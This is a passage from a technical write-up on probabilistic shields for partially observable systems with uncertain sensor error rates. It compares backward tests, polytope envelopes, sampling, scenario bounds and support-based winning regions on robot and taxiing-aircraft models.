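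4. Repeat for every earlier reading, and admit a if Σ b₀(s)V₀(s) ≥ 0, where b₀ is the initial belief.

As a formula, the step from time k to time k − 1 is

Vₖ₋₁(s) = Σₛ′ T(s, aₖ₋₁, s′) · min( Z⁻(oₖ|s′)Vₖ(s′), Z⁺(oₖ|s′)Vₖ(s′) ).

Suppose a system is in one of two states, each with an initial probability of 0.5, and never switches between them. The same reading arrives twice. Each time, its probability is between 0.7 and 0.9 in state 1 and between 0.2 and 0.4 in state 2. The action is allowed only in state 1.

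| | β = 0.7: state 1 | β = 0.7: state 2 | β = 0.8: state 1 | β = 0.8: state 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting value | 0.3 | −0.7 | 0.2 | −0.8 |
| After the latest reading | 0.21 | −0.28 | 0.14 | −0.32 |
| After the earlier reading | 0.147 | −0.112 | 0.098 | −0.128 |
| Times the initial belief | 0.0735 | −0.056 | 0.049 | −0.064 |

The total is 0.0175 at β = 0.7, so the shield admits the action. At β = 0.8 the total is −0.015, so the shield blocks the action. A forward calculation gives the same results, since the lowest possible belief in state 1 after both readings is 0.49/0.65, or about 0.754, which is between the two values of β.

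The test is exact when rates may vary from step to step. A state's weight is never negative, whatever the earlier rates were, so the lowest total always uses the lowest possible value in each state. The rate that produces this value depends only on the value's sign. The varying model allows a separate rate for each state and step, so all of these rates can hold at once.

The envelope, by contrast, discards information at every step. Suppose there are four states that never change, each with an initial probability of 0.25. The action is allowed in states 1 and 2, where the reading's rate is between 0.7 and 0.9. It is forbidden in states 3 and 4, where the rate is between 0.2 and 0.4. If the same reading keeps arriving, the lowest scores are:

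| Readings | Coordinate envelope | Backward test |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0.600 | 0.636 |
| Two | 0.704 | 0.754 |

At β = 0.75, the envelope shield blocks the action after two readings, but the backward test allows it. The backward test therefore gives the same guarantee as the envelope shield while blocking fewer actions.

Scarbro and Mangal's measurements limit how large this benefit could be in the taxiing model. They compared the envelope's lowest scores with the lowest scores among sampled beliefs, where the rates also varied from step to step. The average difference was about 0.05 per action. The exact minimum can't be above the sampled one, so the backward test would raise the lowest scores by at most about 0.05 on average.

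### What the backward test costs

One backward pass takes about t·n² multiplications for each action, where t is the number of readings so far and n is the number of states. For the last step of each of Scarbro and Mangal's test runs, this gives:

| Model | States | Steps | Multiplications per action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxiing aircraft | 16 | 20 | 5,120 |
| Grid with obstacles | 50 | 25 | 62,500 |
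| Cart and pole | 82 | 15 | 100,860 |
| Grid with limited fuel | 344 | 30 | 3,550,080 |

At a billion multiplications per second, the largest of these takes under 4 milliseconds. These counts also assume every state can lead to every other, but a robot in a grid can reach only a few cells in one move. With five possible successors per state, the count in the last row would fall to about 52,000.

Even a fast exact test might not make the largest model usable. Scarbro and Mangal ran a shield on that model that checks only sampled beliefs. At β = 0.6, it got stuck in 81% of runs when they drew the error rates at random from the intervals. Any action that this shield blocks has a reachable belief with a score below β, so the exact test would block it too. Part of the difficulty is that the readings give little information about the fuel level and nearby obstacles.

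The work also grows during a run. The backward pass begins at the end of the history, where new readings arrive, so the shield has to redo the whole pass after each one. With 344 states, the passes in a 30-step run total about 55 million multiplications per action, which is still modest. After 10,000 steps, a single pass would take about 1.2 billion.

The shield can limit this by combining the two methods. It maintains coordinate bounds as before, but also stores the bounds from k steps ago. The backward pass stops at those older bounds, and the sorting method finds the lowest total within them. This is sound because the old bounds contain every belief that was reachable at the time. In the four-state example, a backward pass over only the latest reading gives a lowest score of 0.724, between the envelope's 0.704 and the exact 0.754. A larger k takes more computation but gives a tighter bound.

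The values may also become too small for a computer to represent after several hundred readings, because every reading multiplies them by rates below 1. Dividing all the values by the same positive number at each step fixes this without affecting the shield's decisions, which depend only on the sign of the total. Rounding can still change the sign when the total is close to zero, so a careful implementation would block the action unless the total exceeds the possible rounding error.

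### Why fixed error rates are harder

If the error rates stay fixed for the whole run, the backward test is still sound but no longer exact, because it allows the rates to change between steps.

The earlier example of a nonconvex set shows the effect. The robot's sensor has completely unknown rates of "on" in places A and B, and a rate of 0.5 in C. Between the two readings, "on" and then "off", the robot moves from A to B or from B to A. Suppose the initial belief is 0.05 for A, 0.05 for B and 0.9 for C, and an action is allowed only in C. With fixed rates p and q, the combined weight of A and B is 0.05 × (p + q − 2pq), which is at most 0.05. The weight of C is 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.225, so the lowest score is 0.225/0.275, or about 0.82. If the rates can vary between readings, A and B can each keep their full weight of 0.05, and the lowest score falls to 0.225/0.325, or about 0.69. At β = 0.75,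 the backward test therefore blocks an action that the model with fixed rates would admit.

An exact test for a fixed table cannot set each rate from one sign. If the robot stays in A and the sensor outputs "on" and then "off", the weight of A is proportional to p(1 − p). This is largest at p = 0.5, in the middle of the interval, so checking only the ends would miss the worst case. In general, each weight is a polynomial in the unknown rates whose degree can grow with the number of readings. The shield would have to minimise a ratio of such polynomials over all the rates at once.

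### The same recursion in imprecise probability

Researchers in imprecise probability, which uses sets of distributions instead of single ones, developed this kind of backward calculation long before it was relevant to shields. De Cooman, Hermans and colleagues (2010), in *Epistemic irrelevance in credal nets*, gave an algorithm for networks of uncertain variables that form a tree. A hidden Markov model has a hidden state that changes over time and produces a reading at each step. It is such a tree because the hidden states form a chain and each reading is attached to one of them.

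De Cooman and colleagues' algorithm finds the lowest expected value of a function g, given some observed variables. For a trial value μ, it computes the lowest expected value of g − μ, counting only the outcomes that match the observations. They prove that this quantity is continuous and concave and never rises as μ increases. The largest μ at which it equals zero is the lowest expected value of g given the observations. Because the quantity is concave, straight lines through a few computed values confine this μ to a short interval.

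To evaluate one trial value, the algorithm passes numbers from the leaves of the tree to its root. It multiplies positive numbers by the lower probability of the evidence and negative ones by the upper probability, as the backward test does. A shield is a special case in which g is χₐ and μ is β. Since β is known in advance, the shield needs one pass instead of a search.

The algorithm's running time is linear in the number of variables, so it grows in proportion to the length of the history. The algorithm also allows sets of transition probabilities. If the machine's motion were uncertain, a shield could use these sets by taking the lowest average over the possible transitions instead of the ordinary average. The algorithm requires only that the observations have a positive upper probability, which matters for Clopper-Pearson intervals because their lower end is zero for any reading that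 never occurred in the test images.

The tree algorithm assumes epistemic irrelevance, which means that learning one variable does not change the bounds on another. The more common assumption, strong independence, treats the set as a collection of ordinary models and can give narrower bounds. De Cooman and colleagues warn that their algorithm does not, in general, solve the problem under strong independence. This makes no difference for the shield, because each least favourable rate depends only on the step and the state. Together, these rates form an ordinary table for every step, which the varying model already permits.

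Representing a convex set of distributions by its lowest expected values loses no information. *An efficient algorithm for estimating state sequences in imprecise hidden Markov models* (2012) notes that closed convex sets correspond one to one with the functions that give their lowest expected values. This requires the lowest expected value of every numerical function of the state. The lowest scores of the actions carry less information, since different convex sets can share them, but a shield needs only these scores to decide which actions to admit at the current step.

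### Tracking forwards or unrolling the history

*Runtime Monitors for Markov Decision Processes* (Junges, Torfah and Seshia, 2021) compares forward and history-based calculations experimentally. Its monitor estimates the risk that a hidden state poses. In one example, a landing aircraft uses a noisy sensor to track a vehicle that may cross the runway. The sensor's error rates are known, but the vehicle's decisions are not, so the monitor calculates the risk for the decisions that make it highest.

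The forward method of Junges and colleagues stores the corners of the set of possible beliefs. They construct models with 2n + 1 states in which this set has 2ⁿ corners, so 41 states are enough for more than a million. They also prove that a monitor can't always discard the corners that currently look harmless, since later readings may turn any of them into the worst case. Rounding small probabilities down to zero is unsafe too. In their example, replacing a belief of 1/4 with zero makes a possible later reading look impossible, and the resulting error in the risk can be arbitrarily large. They left open whether a short list of linear constraints could describe the set and be updated efficiently. Scarbro and Mangal's template polytopes do this, but they include some unreachable beliefs.

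The alternative is to unroll the model by making one copy of the states for each step of the history. Any path that contradicts a reading returns to the start, as if the run were repeated until the readings matched. The highest probability of reaching a goal state in the unrolled model equals the risk. The calculation takes polynomial time, but its memory use grows with the length of the history. Junges and colleagues show that the worst decisions need to depend only on the current state and the step number.

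An interval shield fits this framework if the two ends of each interval become two choices in the corresponding state. The risk is 1 in states where the action is not allowed and 0 elsewhere, and the shield blocks the action if the risk exceeds 1 − β. The returns to the start create loops, which require an iterative solver. The backward test has no loops because it subtracts β first and then checks only the sign of the result.

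Junges and colleagues ran 50 random histories per model on a single laptop core, with a one-second limit per reading. The table shows how many histories each method completed. The unrolling figures are for an exact solver.

| Model | States | Forward, 100 readings | Forward, 500 readings | Unrolling, 100 readings | Unrolling, 500 readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second robot with limited visibility | 2,161 | 1 | 1 | 50 | 49 |
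| Airport, smaller | 20,232 | 0 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Airport, larger | 41,820 | 0 | 0 | 50 | 11 |
| Robot that must recharge | 90,145 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 46 |
| Second robot with hidden intentions | 377,101 | 50 | 50 | 49 | 45 |

Which method works depends more on how many states remain possible after the readings than on how many states the model has. The forward method completed all 50 histories on the largest model and only one on the smallest. In the largest model, the monitor sees everything except the other robot's intended direction, so at most four states were possible at a time. In the smallest, the other robot is visible only at close range, so many positions fit the same readings.

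The unrolled model is also smaller when readings exclude states. On the larger airport model, it had about 1,000 states on average after 100 readings, far fewer than 100 copies of the model's 41,820 states. A backward test could skip excluded states too, although with Clopper-Pearson intervals only the transitions can exclude a state, never a reading alone.

The choice of solver also made a large difference. On the smaller airport model, 500 readings took 11.9 seconds with the exact solver and 0.6 seconds with optimistic value iteration, which repeatedly improves an estimate. But on the smallest model, optimistic value iteration completed only 36 of the 50 histories at 100 readings, while the exact solver completed all 50. Junges and colleagues attribute such failures to unlikely histories, which make the unrolled model numerically difficult.

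### Value iteration for visible states

A linear program can also compute the table of actions that are safe in each true state. Faster methods exist for this offline calculation, and they raise a question of soundness that also applies to shields for hidden states. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall, 2025) builds a shield for visible states from the lowest achievable probability of ever reaching an unsafe state. A linear program can compute this probability in polynomial time, but the paper describes that approach as inefficient in practice and uses value iteration instead.

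Ordinary value iteration starts with a risk of 1 in unsafe states and 0 everywhere else. It then repeatedly updates each state's risk to the average risk of its successors under the safest action. The estimates rise towards the true values, so a shield that uses them too early may allow unsafe actions. Suppose a machine has a 1% chance of failing at each step, a 1% chance of reaching permanent safety and a 98% chance of staying in its current state. Its true risk of failure is 50%, but the estimate is 9% after 10 rounds and 43% after 100.

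Hamel-De le Court and colleagues therefore require an upper bound that does not increase in any state after one more round of value iteration. In the example, a guess of 0.51 becomes 0.01 + 0.98 × 0.51 = 0.5098, which is lower, so 0.51 is a valid upper bound. A guess of 0.49 rises to 0.4902, so it does not meet the requirement. They list three algorithms that produce such bounds (interval iteration, sound value iteration and optimistic value iteration), none of which is clearly the fastest overall.

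The backward test for hidden states covers a finite history, so it reaches its exact answer after t rounds and does not have this convergence problem. Sound value iteration would be useful earlier, when a designer computes the table Ω for a large model and the safety requirement has no time limit.

### Faster solvers for the remaining programs

A shield still needs linear programs if its template includes combined directions or if error rates are linked across states. All the programs in one update share the same constraints and differ only in what they maximise. A simplex solver, which moves from corner to corner of the feasible region, can therefore start each program at the corner where the last one ended. This warm start avoids a new search for a feasible point.

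The programs in one update are also independent, so separate processor cores can solve them at the same time. With 16 cores and no overhead, the 83.1 milliseconds for the taxiing model would fall to about 5.2. Even this best case would be more than 500 times slower than tracking a single belief. Scarbro and Mangal do not report measurements of warm starts or parallel solving.

Graphics processors can run many simple calculations at once, and some linear programming solvers use them to improve an approximate solution over many rounds. The programs here are small for such solvers. With 344 states, each program has about 1,400 to 1,700 variables in its original form, so any speedup would have to come from solving hundreds of them together.

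An approximate solver keeps the shield sound only if its bounds are at least as loose as the exact ones. Every linear program has a companion problem, called its dual, and any feasible solution of the dual gives an upper limit on the original maximum. If the shield uses that limit as its bound, it can stop the solver early and remain sound. The envelope is then slightly larger than necessary, and the shield may block a few more actions.

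## Sampling possible beliefs instead of bounding them

Scarbro and Mangal also built a shield that takes less computation and solves no linear programs. It keeps a list of beliefs that admissible error rates could have produced, updates each one with ordinary Bayesian arithmetic, and tests the worst one. This sampling shield ran on all four of their models, including the two that were too large for the polytope shield. It has no soundness guarantee, because the worst reachable belief may not be on the list.

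### How the sampling shield works

The shield stores up to 500 beliefs. After each action and reading, it updates them as follows:

1. Pass every stored belief through the transition probabilities of the action.
2. Draw 100 vectors of rates for the reading. Each vector contains one admissible rate for every state.
3. Combine every predicted belief with every vector and normalise the results. This gives up to 50,000 new beliefs.
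4. For each state, keep the belief that gives it the lowest probability and the belief that gives it the highest. Fill the remaining places at random.
5. Compute each action's score at every belief kept, and admit the action if its lowest score is at least β.

The fourth step, which the first version of the paper describes, stops the list from growing a hundredfold with every reading by limiting it to 500 beliefs. A system with 16 states has at most 32 extreme beliefs, but one with 344 states could have up to 688, so the shield may have to drop some of them. The actual number is often smaller because one belief can be extreme for several states.

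Even a complete set of extremes can leave out the belief that matters. Suppose an action is allowed only in states 1 and 2, and the candidates include these three:

| Belief | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.6 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 |

Belief C has the lowest score, but it is not extreme for any single state. The shield keeps it only if it is picked at random, and with 468 free places for almost 50,000 candidates, the chance of that is below 1%. A designer could fix this particular problem by reserving one place per action for the belief with the lowest score.

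### Why a sample misses the worst case

Missing even one possible belief loses the polytope shield's guarantee, because that belief may be the one the true error rates produce. A score above β for every sampled belief therefore does not prove that the action is safe.

Random draws get worse at finding the lowest score as the number of states grows. The earlier four-state example, in which half the states allow the action, extends to any even number of states with equal predicted probabilities. The reading still has a rate between 0.7 and 0.9 in each allowed state and between 0.2 and 0.4 in each forbidden one, and the lowest possible score after one reading is still about 0.636. Reaching it requires the lowest rate in every allowed state and the highest rate in every forbidden state at the same time. If the shield draws each rate uniformly from its interval, high and low draws mostly cancel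 out:

| States | Exact lowest score | Typical lowest score in 100 draws |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.636 | 0.65 |
| 16 | 0.636 | 0.69 |
| 344 | 0.636 | 0.72 |

At β = 0.7, the sample of 100 would usually be enough to block the action with 2 or 16 states, but not with 344. Sampling only the endpoints of the intervals helps a little, lowering the figure for 344 states to about 0.71. There are 65,536 combinations of endpoints for 16 states and about 10¹⁰³ for 344, so 100 draws are unlikely to include the worst one in either case.

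The single-belief shield is the limiting case, with one belief and one vector of rates, estimated from the test images instead of drawn at random. In this example, its score is 0.727 if the estimates are at the midpoints of the intervals. With 344 states, 100 random draws therefore lower the score by less than 0.01 compared with a single belief. If its list does not include the belief based on the estimated rates, the sampling shield can even be less cautious than the single-belief shield.

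### The gap between the envelope and the samples

The average difference reported earlier, about 0.05 between the envelope's lowest score and the samples' lowest score, comes from 200 runs of the taxiing model. Scarbro and Mangal used two samplers on the same histories. One drew new rates at every step, and the other drew a table of rates once and used it for the whole run.

| Gap between lowest scores | Rates vary at each step | Rates stay fixed |
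|---|---|---|
| Mean per action | 0.0475 | 0.0626 |
| Mean over runs | 0.443 | 0.541 |
| Median over runs | 0.357 | 0.464 |
| 90th percentile over runs | 0.980 | 0.994 |

The paper does not define the figures for whole runs, but they are probably the largest gap in each run, since the first version reports similar statistics under the name "max-gap". If so, the two methods usually agree closely but disagree badly at some point in many runs. In a tenth of the runs, the gap reached at least 0.98. At those moments, the envelope included a belief under which the action was almost certainly forbidden, while under every sampled belief it was almost certainly allowed.

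A small gap is good evidence that both methods are accurate, because the exact lowest score lies between the two they produce. A large gap could come from a loose envelope, a sample that missed the worst belief, or both. The backward test could distinguish these causes by finding the exact lowest score on the same histories, with one pass per threshold.

The gap is larger for fixed rates, by about 0.015 per action. Scarbro and Mangal interpret this difference as an estimate of the extra caution from guarding against changing rates. But part of it may arise because the fixed-rate sampler searches its smaller set of beliefs less thoroughly. That sampler has to keep the rates it drew at the start, while the varying-rate sampler can pick out extreme beliefs at every step and build on them.

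The averages also include many actions for which the gap makes no difference. If the envelope's lowest score is 0.96 and the sample's is 0.99, both shields admit the action at β = 0.9. The shields disagree only when β falls between the two scores. The study covers only the 16-state model, because a similar comparison for 82 or 344 states would need an envelope that the linear programs could not compute in practice.

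### Adding a margin to the sample

A sample can support a guarantee if the shield adds a safety margin and draws enough beliefs. The theory comes from reachability analysis, which studies the outputs that a system can produce from a set of inputs. *Sampling-based Reachability Analysis* (Lew and Pavone, 2020) computes the outputs of random inputs and takes their convex hull. This hull can be too small because the sample can miss extreme outputs, just as the sampling shield can miss a bad belief. *A Simple and Efficient Sampling-based Algorithm for General Reachability Analysis* (Lew, Janson and colleagues, 2021) therefore extends the hull by a distance ε in every direction. A shield that needs only an action's lowest score can do the same by subtracting ε from the lowest score in the sample.

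Their bound on the number of samples uses three quantities:

- L limits how fast the output can change. Moving the input by a distance x changes the output by at most Lx.
- Λ is a lower limit on the probability that a random draw lands within ε/(2L) of any given point on the boundary of the input set.
- D is the number of balls of radius ε/(2L) needed to cover that boundary.

If every ball contains a sample, every boundary point is within ε/L of a sample, and its output is within ε of a sampled output. The probability that M draws leave at least one ball empty is at most

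δ = D(1 − Λ)ᴹ.

The argument also requires that the boundary of the input set produce the whole boundary of the output set. A belief update meets this condition because multiplying all the rates by the same number does not change the belief, so any vector of rates can be scaled up until one of them reaches the top of its interval.

To apply the bound to one update from a known belief, take the n unknown rates of the latest reading as the inputs and rescale each interval to length 1. Suppose the draws are uniform and the margin ε equals L. This is a generous margin, at least as large as any change that one rate could cause by moving across its whole interval. The radius is then 0.5, and Lew and colleagues' general limit on D becomes (2n)ⁿ. For a failure probability δ of 0.0001, the bound gives:

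| Unknown rates | Λ | Samples required |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.196 | 55 |
| 16 | 5.5 × 10⁻¹¹ | 1.2 × 10¹² |
| 344 | 1.2 × 10⁻⁴³³ | 2 × 10⁴³⁶ |

These figures are for a single update. If the rates can vary, each further reading adds n unknowns, so a 20-step taxiing run has 320.

The bound is very pessimistic for 16 states. In the earlier example with equal predicted probabilities, L is about 0.064, and 100 draws typically come within 0.055 of the exact lowest score. Lew and colleagues also found smaller errors in their experiments than their theory predicted, especially when they drew more samples near the boundary. But with 344 states, L is only about 0.014 and the typical error is about 0.08, so 100 draws with this margin really would be too few.

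The method works well when there are few unknowns. In one of Lew and colleagues' tests, a neural network controlled a system whose state was two numbers, and 1,400 starting states drawn from the boundary of the initial set were enough for a margin of 0.02 and a failure probability of 0.0001. They also used 1,000 samples to steer a spacecraft-like robot on a flat table. The robot's mass was uncertain, and an unknown force acted on it in two directions. The controller ran ten times a second and avoided the obstacles, while a version that ignored the uncertainty hit one.

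### Covering most of the distribution

Scenario optimisation requires far fewer samples because its guarantee is weaker. It fits a set to N independent random draws and limits the probability that another draw from the same distribution will fall outside the set. For a shield, the set could be a box with a lower and an upper bound on each state's probability. The tightest bounds are the lowest and highest probabilities sampled for that state.

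This guarantee weakens as the number of states grows. If the box is fitted to all but one of N + 1 independent draws, the remaining draw can fall outside it only if that draw has the lowest or highest probability for some state. With n states, at most 2n draws can do so, so the probability that the remaining draw falls outside is at most 2n/(N + 1). For N = 500, this bound is 6.4% with 16 states. With 344 states it exceeds 100%, so it gives no information.

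*Reachability of Linear Uncertain Systems* (2021) gives a bound that also specifies a confidence level:

N ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/δ) + m).

Here m is the number of quantities to fit, and ε is now a probability instead of a distance. With confidence 1 − δ, the fitted set misses at most a share ε of the distribution. The underlying theory requires a convex problem with a unique solution, as *Convex Computations for Controlled Safety Invariant Sets of Black-box Discrete-time Dynamical Systems* (2025) sets out, and fitting a box meets both conditions. For ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.0001, the bound requires:

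| What the shield fits | m | Samples required |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest score of one action, any number of states | 1 | 2,043 |
| Box for 16 states | 32 | 8,243 |
| Box for 344 states | 688 | 139,443 |

Two refinements in *Data-Driven Reachability with Scenario Optimization and the Holdout Method* (2025) can reduce these numbers. The "wait-and-judge" approach fits the set, then counts the draws whose removal would change it. This count can be well below 2n if the history has ruled out many states. The holdout method checks the finished set against fresh draws. If a set misses more than 1% of the distribution, the chance that 917 fresh draws all fall inside it is below 0.0001, regardless of the number of states.

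Another variant, summarised in *Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis* (2026), discards some of the draws to get a smaller set. This suits a shield poorly because the discarded draws could be the beliefs in which an action is most dangerous.

All these guarantees depend on the distribution from which the shield draws its rates, which is their main weakness. In the 344-state example, nearly all uniform draws score above 0.7, so scenario optimisation would support admitting the action at β = 0.7. But an admissible set of rates gives a score of 0.636, and we have no reason to think that a camera's true error rates are uniform random draws from their intervals. Lew and colleagues make the same distinction when they contrast their method with earlier work by Devonport and Arcak, who fitted ellipsoids and boxes to systems whose inputs have a known distribution.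 A scenario guarantee would be more meaningful if the designer had good evidence for a particular distribution of error rates.

The 500 beliefs in Scarbro and Mangal's shield would not qualify in any case, because they are not independent. Many of them descend from the same earlier beliefs, and the shield selects some because they are extreme. To make them independent, the shield would have to draw new rates for the whole history at every step. Reusing the old draws would be a problem even without the selection, because those draws helped determine which actions the machine took.

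### When sampling is worth its cost

If each state's rate can vary independently at every step, the backward test is exact and takes less computation than sampling. Near the end of a taxiing run, one update of the sampling shield takes about 930,000 multiplications, compared with 5,120 per action for the backward test. With 344 states, the counts are about 76 million and 3.6 million. A scenario guarantee would take even more computation, because the shield would need to redraw the rates for a whole history about 2,000 times, and each redraw takes about as much work as one backward pass.

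Sampling is more useful when the rates are fixed or linked across states, because the backward test then guards against combinations of rates that cannot occur. Suppose all of a camera's error rates depend on two unknowns, the brightness of the light and the wetness of the ground, and both stay constant during a run. The shield can draw values for these two unknowns and calculate the whole table of rates from them. With both unknowns scaled to run from 0 to 1, the margin bound requires 55 draws at ε = L, and about 8,400 for a margin ten times smaller, however many states the model has. These counts include the draws needed to cover all combinations of brightness and wetness, not only those on the boundary.

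The designer would still need a reliable value for L and would need to know how the error rates depend on light and water. L can grow during a run, because a small change in brightness affects the weight of every reading in the history. Keeping the same margin would then take more samples as the run gets longer.

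## Shrinking the model: belief supports, sub-models and merged states

The polytope shield solves four linear programs per state at every step, so shrinking the model would save time. A designer can drop the probabilities and track only which states are possible, split a large model into parts, or merge similar states. All three methods discard information, so the shield may block safe actions that it would allow with the full model.

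### Tracking only the possible states

To update a belief support (the set of states with probability above zero) after action a and reading o, a shield needs only a graph of which moves and readings are possible:

B′ = { s′ : T(s, a, s′) > 0 for some s in B, and Z(o|s′) > 0 }.

Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, use supports to protect controllers while they learn. Their shield enforces a reach-avoid specification: the machine must reach a goal with probability 1 and never enter an unsafe state. Whether some policy can meet such an all-or-nothing requirement from a given belief depends only on the belief's support, not on the exact probabilities, as Junges, Jansen and Seshia explain in *Enforcing Almost-Sure Reachability in POMDPs* (2020).

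The supports from which such a policy exists form the winning region. For the "avoid" part alone, a designer could compute it offline as follows:

1. List the possible supports and the supports that each action can lead to.
2. Remove every support that contains an unsafe state.
3. Remove every support in which each action could lead to one already removed.
4. Repeat the third step until nothing changes. The remaining supports are the winning region.

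At run time, the shield tracks the current support and allows an action only if every support the action could lead to is in the region. The "reach" part also removes dead ends, from which the machine can no longer reach its goal.

The taxiing aircraft shows why supports disappear in the third step. The aircraft must turn right when it is at the far left and pointing left, and must turn left when it is at the far right and pointing right, so a support that contains both states has no safe action. In Scarbro and Mangal's version of the taxiing model, no winning support remains.

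When a winning region exists, its guarantee is stronger than the polytope shield's. The machine never enters an unsafe state, however long the run lasts, whereas the bound (βγ)^H shrinks with every step. The guarantee also holds for any transition probabilities, provided the graph is right. The graph may include moves that never happen for the "avoid" part, since these only make the supports larger, but it must be exact for the "reach" part, because such moves could falsely make the goal look reachable.

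### How one unlikely state blocks an action

Suppose a robot is in one of four cells in a row, with a wall before cell 1 and a drop after cell 4. It can wait, move one cell forward or move one cell back. (Moving back in cell 1 leaves it against the wall.) Moving forward is safe everywhere except in cell 4. The initial belief is 0.3 for each of the first three cells and 0.1 for cell 4. A sensor outputs "clear" with probability 0.8 in the first three cells and 0.08 in cell 4. If the robot waits and the sensor keeps giving that reading, the numbers change as follows:

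| "Clear" readings | Belief in cell 4 | Score for moving forward | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 0.9 | {1, 2, 3, 4} |
| One | 0.011 | 0.989 | {1, 2, 3, 4} |
| Two | 0.0011 | 0.9989 | {1, 2, 3, 4} |
| Three | 0.0001 | 0.9999 | {1, 2, 3, 4} |

At β = 0.95, a shield that tracks the belief allows the robot to move forward after one reading. The support shield still blocks the move after three readings, and would block it after a thousand, because a "clear" reading is always possible in cell 4. Scarbro and Mangal point out that a support treats a state with probability 0.0001 the same as one with probability 0.49.

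The robot can get past the block by moving back once. This changes the support to {1, 2, 3}, and the shield then allows a forward move. A machine that can't reverse wouldn't have this option. Carr and colleagues saw a milder form of the problem in a grid world where an agent evades a faster robot. Their shield blocked moves that were very unlikely to cause a collision.

The number of possible supports also grows quickly. Four states have 2⁴ − 1 = 15. Starting from {1, 2, 3, 4}, the robot's moves alone can produce the 10 that are unbroken runs of cells, such as {2, 3}. Suppose the robot also has a radio that sometimes picks up a beacon, but never in cell 2. Hearing the beacon removes cell 2 from the support, which also makes {1, 3}, {2, 4} and {1, 3, 4} reachable. The maximum for n states is 2ⁿ − 1, so it roughly doubles with each extra state. It is 65,535 for 16 states, about 10¹⁵ for 50,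 and about 4 × 10¹⁰³ for 344.

Deciding whether a support is winning is EXPTIME-complete, so any algorithm takes exponential time in the worst case. Chatterjee, Chmelik and Davies (2015) note in *A Symbolic SAT-based Algorithm for Almost-sure Reachability with Small Strategies in POMDPs* that when the required probability is below 1, no algorithm can decide in general whether a policy reaches a goal with at least that probability, or even approximate the answer. The polytope shield avoids this difficulty because it only checks the current beliefs against a table that the designer computed for visible states, and does not search for a policy.

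### Finding winning supports with a SAT solver

A designer can often find a large winning region without listing all the supports. Chatterjee, Chmelik and Davies search for simple policies with a SAT solver, a program that looks for true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula. In the basic version, the policy is memoryless, so it chooses its action from the latest reading alone. The formula has variables for the actions the policy takes after each reading and for the states it can then reach. Its constraints exclude the unsafe states and require a path to the goal from every reachable state.

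Many problems have no memoryless solution. In an example from Junges, Jansen and Seshia, three passages lead south from a corridor, the middle one to the goal and the outer two to traps. A robot must go south in the middle passage and north in the outer ones, but no memoryless policy can do both because the passages look alike from the inside. However, a memoryless policy does exist that works from the two ends of the corridor.

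Junges, Jansen and Seshia add this known policy to the model as a shortcut, a new action that leads straight to the goal from any state where the policy wins and to a trap from any other state. The solver can then find a policy for the outer passages, which is to go north and take the shortcut. Repeating this builds complicated policies out of simple ones.

The supports found after each round already form a valid winning region, so a designer can stop early without losing safety. The method may miss winning supports that need more memory, which makes the shield more restrictive but still safe. It saves space by storing only the largest winning supports, since every subset of a winning support is also winning.

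Junges, Jansen and Seshia tested the method on one laptop core, with a 15-minute time limit. They compared it with a model checker that works on a compressed description of all the supports.

| Model | States | Supports | SAT method | Model checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid with obstacles | 65 | 2.9 × 10¹⁷ | 30 s | Out of memory |
| Rover with limited fuel | 270 | 5.6 × 10¹⁴ | 6 s | 219 s |
| Collecting rocks | 816 | 7.7 × 10²⁵ | 753 s | Timed out |
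| Evading a faster robot | 8,108 | 4.4 × 10¹¹ | 613 s | Timed out |
| Avoiding patrols | 13,021 | 2.9 × 10¹⁷ | 745 s | Timed out |

The number of supports does not predict the running time well. The obstacle grid and the patrol model have about the same number of supports, but one took 25 times as long as the other. Junges, Jansen and Seshia report that the regions matched the largest possible ones in their benchmarks, although the model checker finished on only three of the twelve models.

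Scarbro and Mangal could not compute a support shield for the 344-state fuel model because they listed the reachable supports one by one, and there were too many. The SAT method might well finish on this model, since it solved a similar one with 270 states in 6 seconds. The resulting shield could still be useless, because Scarbro and Mangal removed the readings that reveal a crash or an empty tank, and this may leave few winning supports.

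### Readings that never occurred in the tests

With a neural network, the designer has to decide which readings are impossible, and test images cannot prove that a reading is impossible. TaxiNet never mistook the far left for the far right in the tests, but the true rate of that error could still be as high as 0.9%. If the graph treats the error as impossible and it happens once, the shield removes the far left from the support and may then allow a left turn that takes the aircraft off the taxiway. Scarbro and Mangal compute their support shield from estimated rates, so it has this weakness wherever an estimate is zero.

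The cautious alternative is to include every reading that the data cannot rule out. With Clopper-Pearson intervals, that means every reading in every state. Only the machine's moves could then shrink the support, as in the example of the robot that backs up against the wall.

Supports are therefore better suited to sensors with readings that are impossible in some states. Many of the grid worlds in these experiments have such sensors. For example, a robot with a limited vision range cannot see another robot on the far side of the grid.

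### Splitting a model into rooms

Solving several small models usually takes much less work than solving one large one, because the number of supports grows exponentially with the number of states. In *Safe POMDP Online Planning via Shielding*, Sheng, Parker and Feng (2023) apply this approach, which they call factored shielding, to a planner that chooses each action by simulating thousands of possible futures.

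In their main example, a robot crosses a 6 × 6 grid of four rooms with nine cells each. A move takes it one cell with probability 0.8 and two cells with probability 0.2. The sub-model for the first room contains its nine cells and the four cells outside that a single move can reach. The robot's run ends in the sub-model when it reaches one of these outside cells. The algorithm works backwards from the goal:

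1. Compute the winning region of the room that contains the goal.
2. In each neighbouring room, treat the exits that are winning in the solved room as goals.
3. Compute the neighbour's winning region, then update its own neighbours in the same way.
4. Stop when no room gains new goals.

Sheng and colleagues prove that the rooms' regions together form a winning region for the whole grid. A robot that starts in any of them can reach a winning exit, continue from there in the next room, and so on until it reaches the goal.

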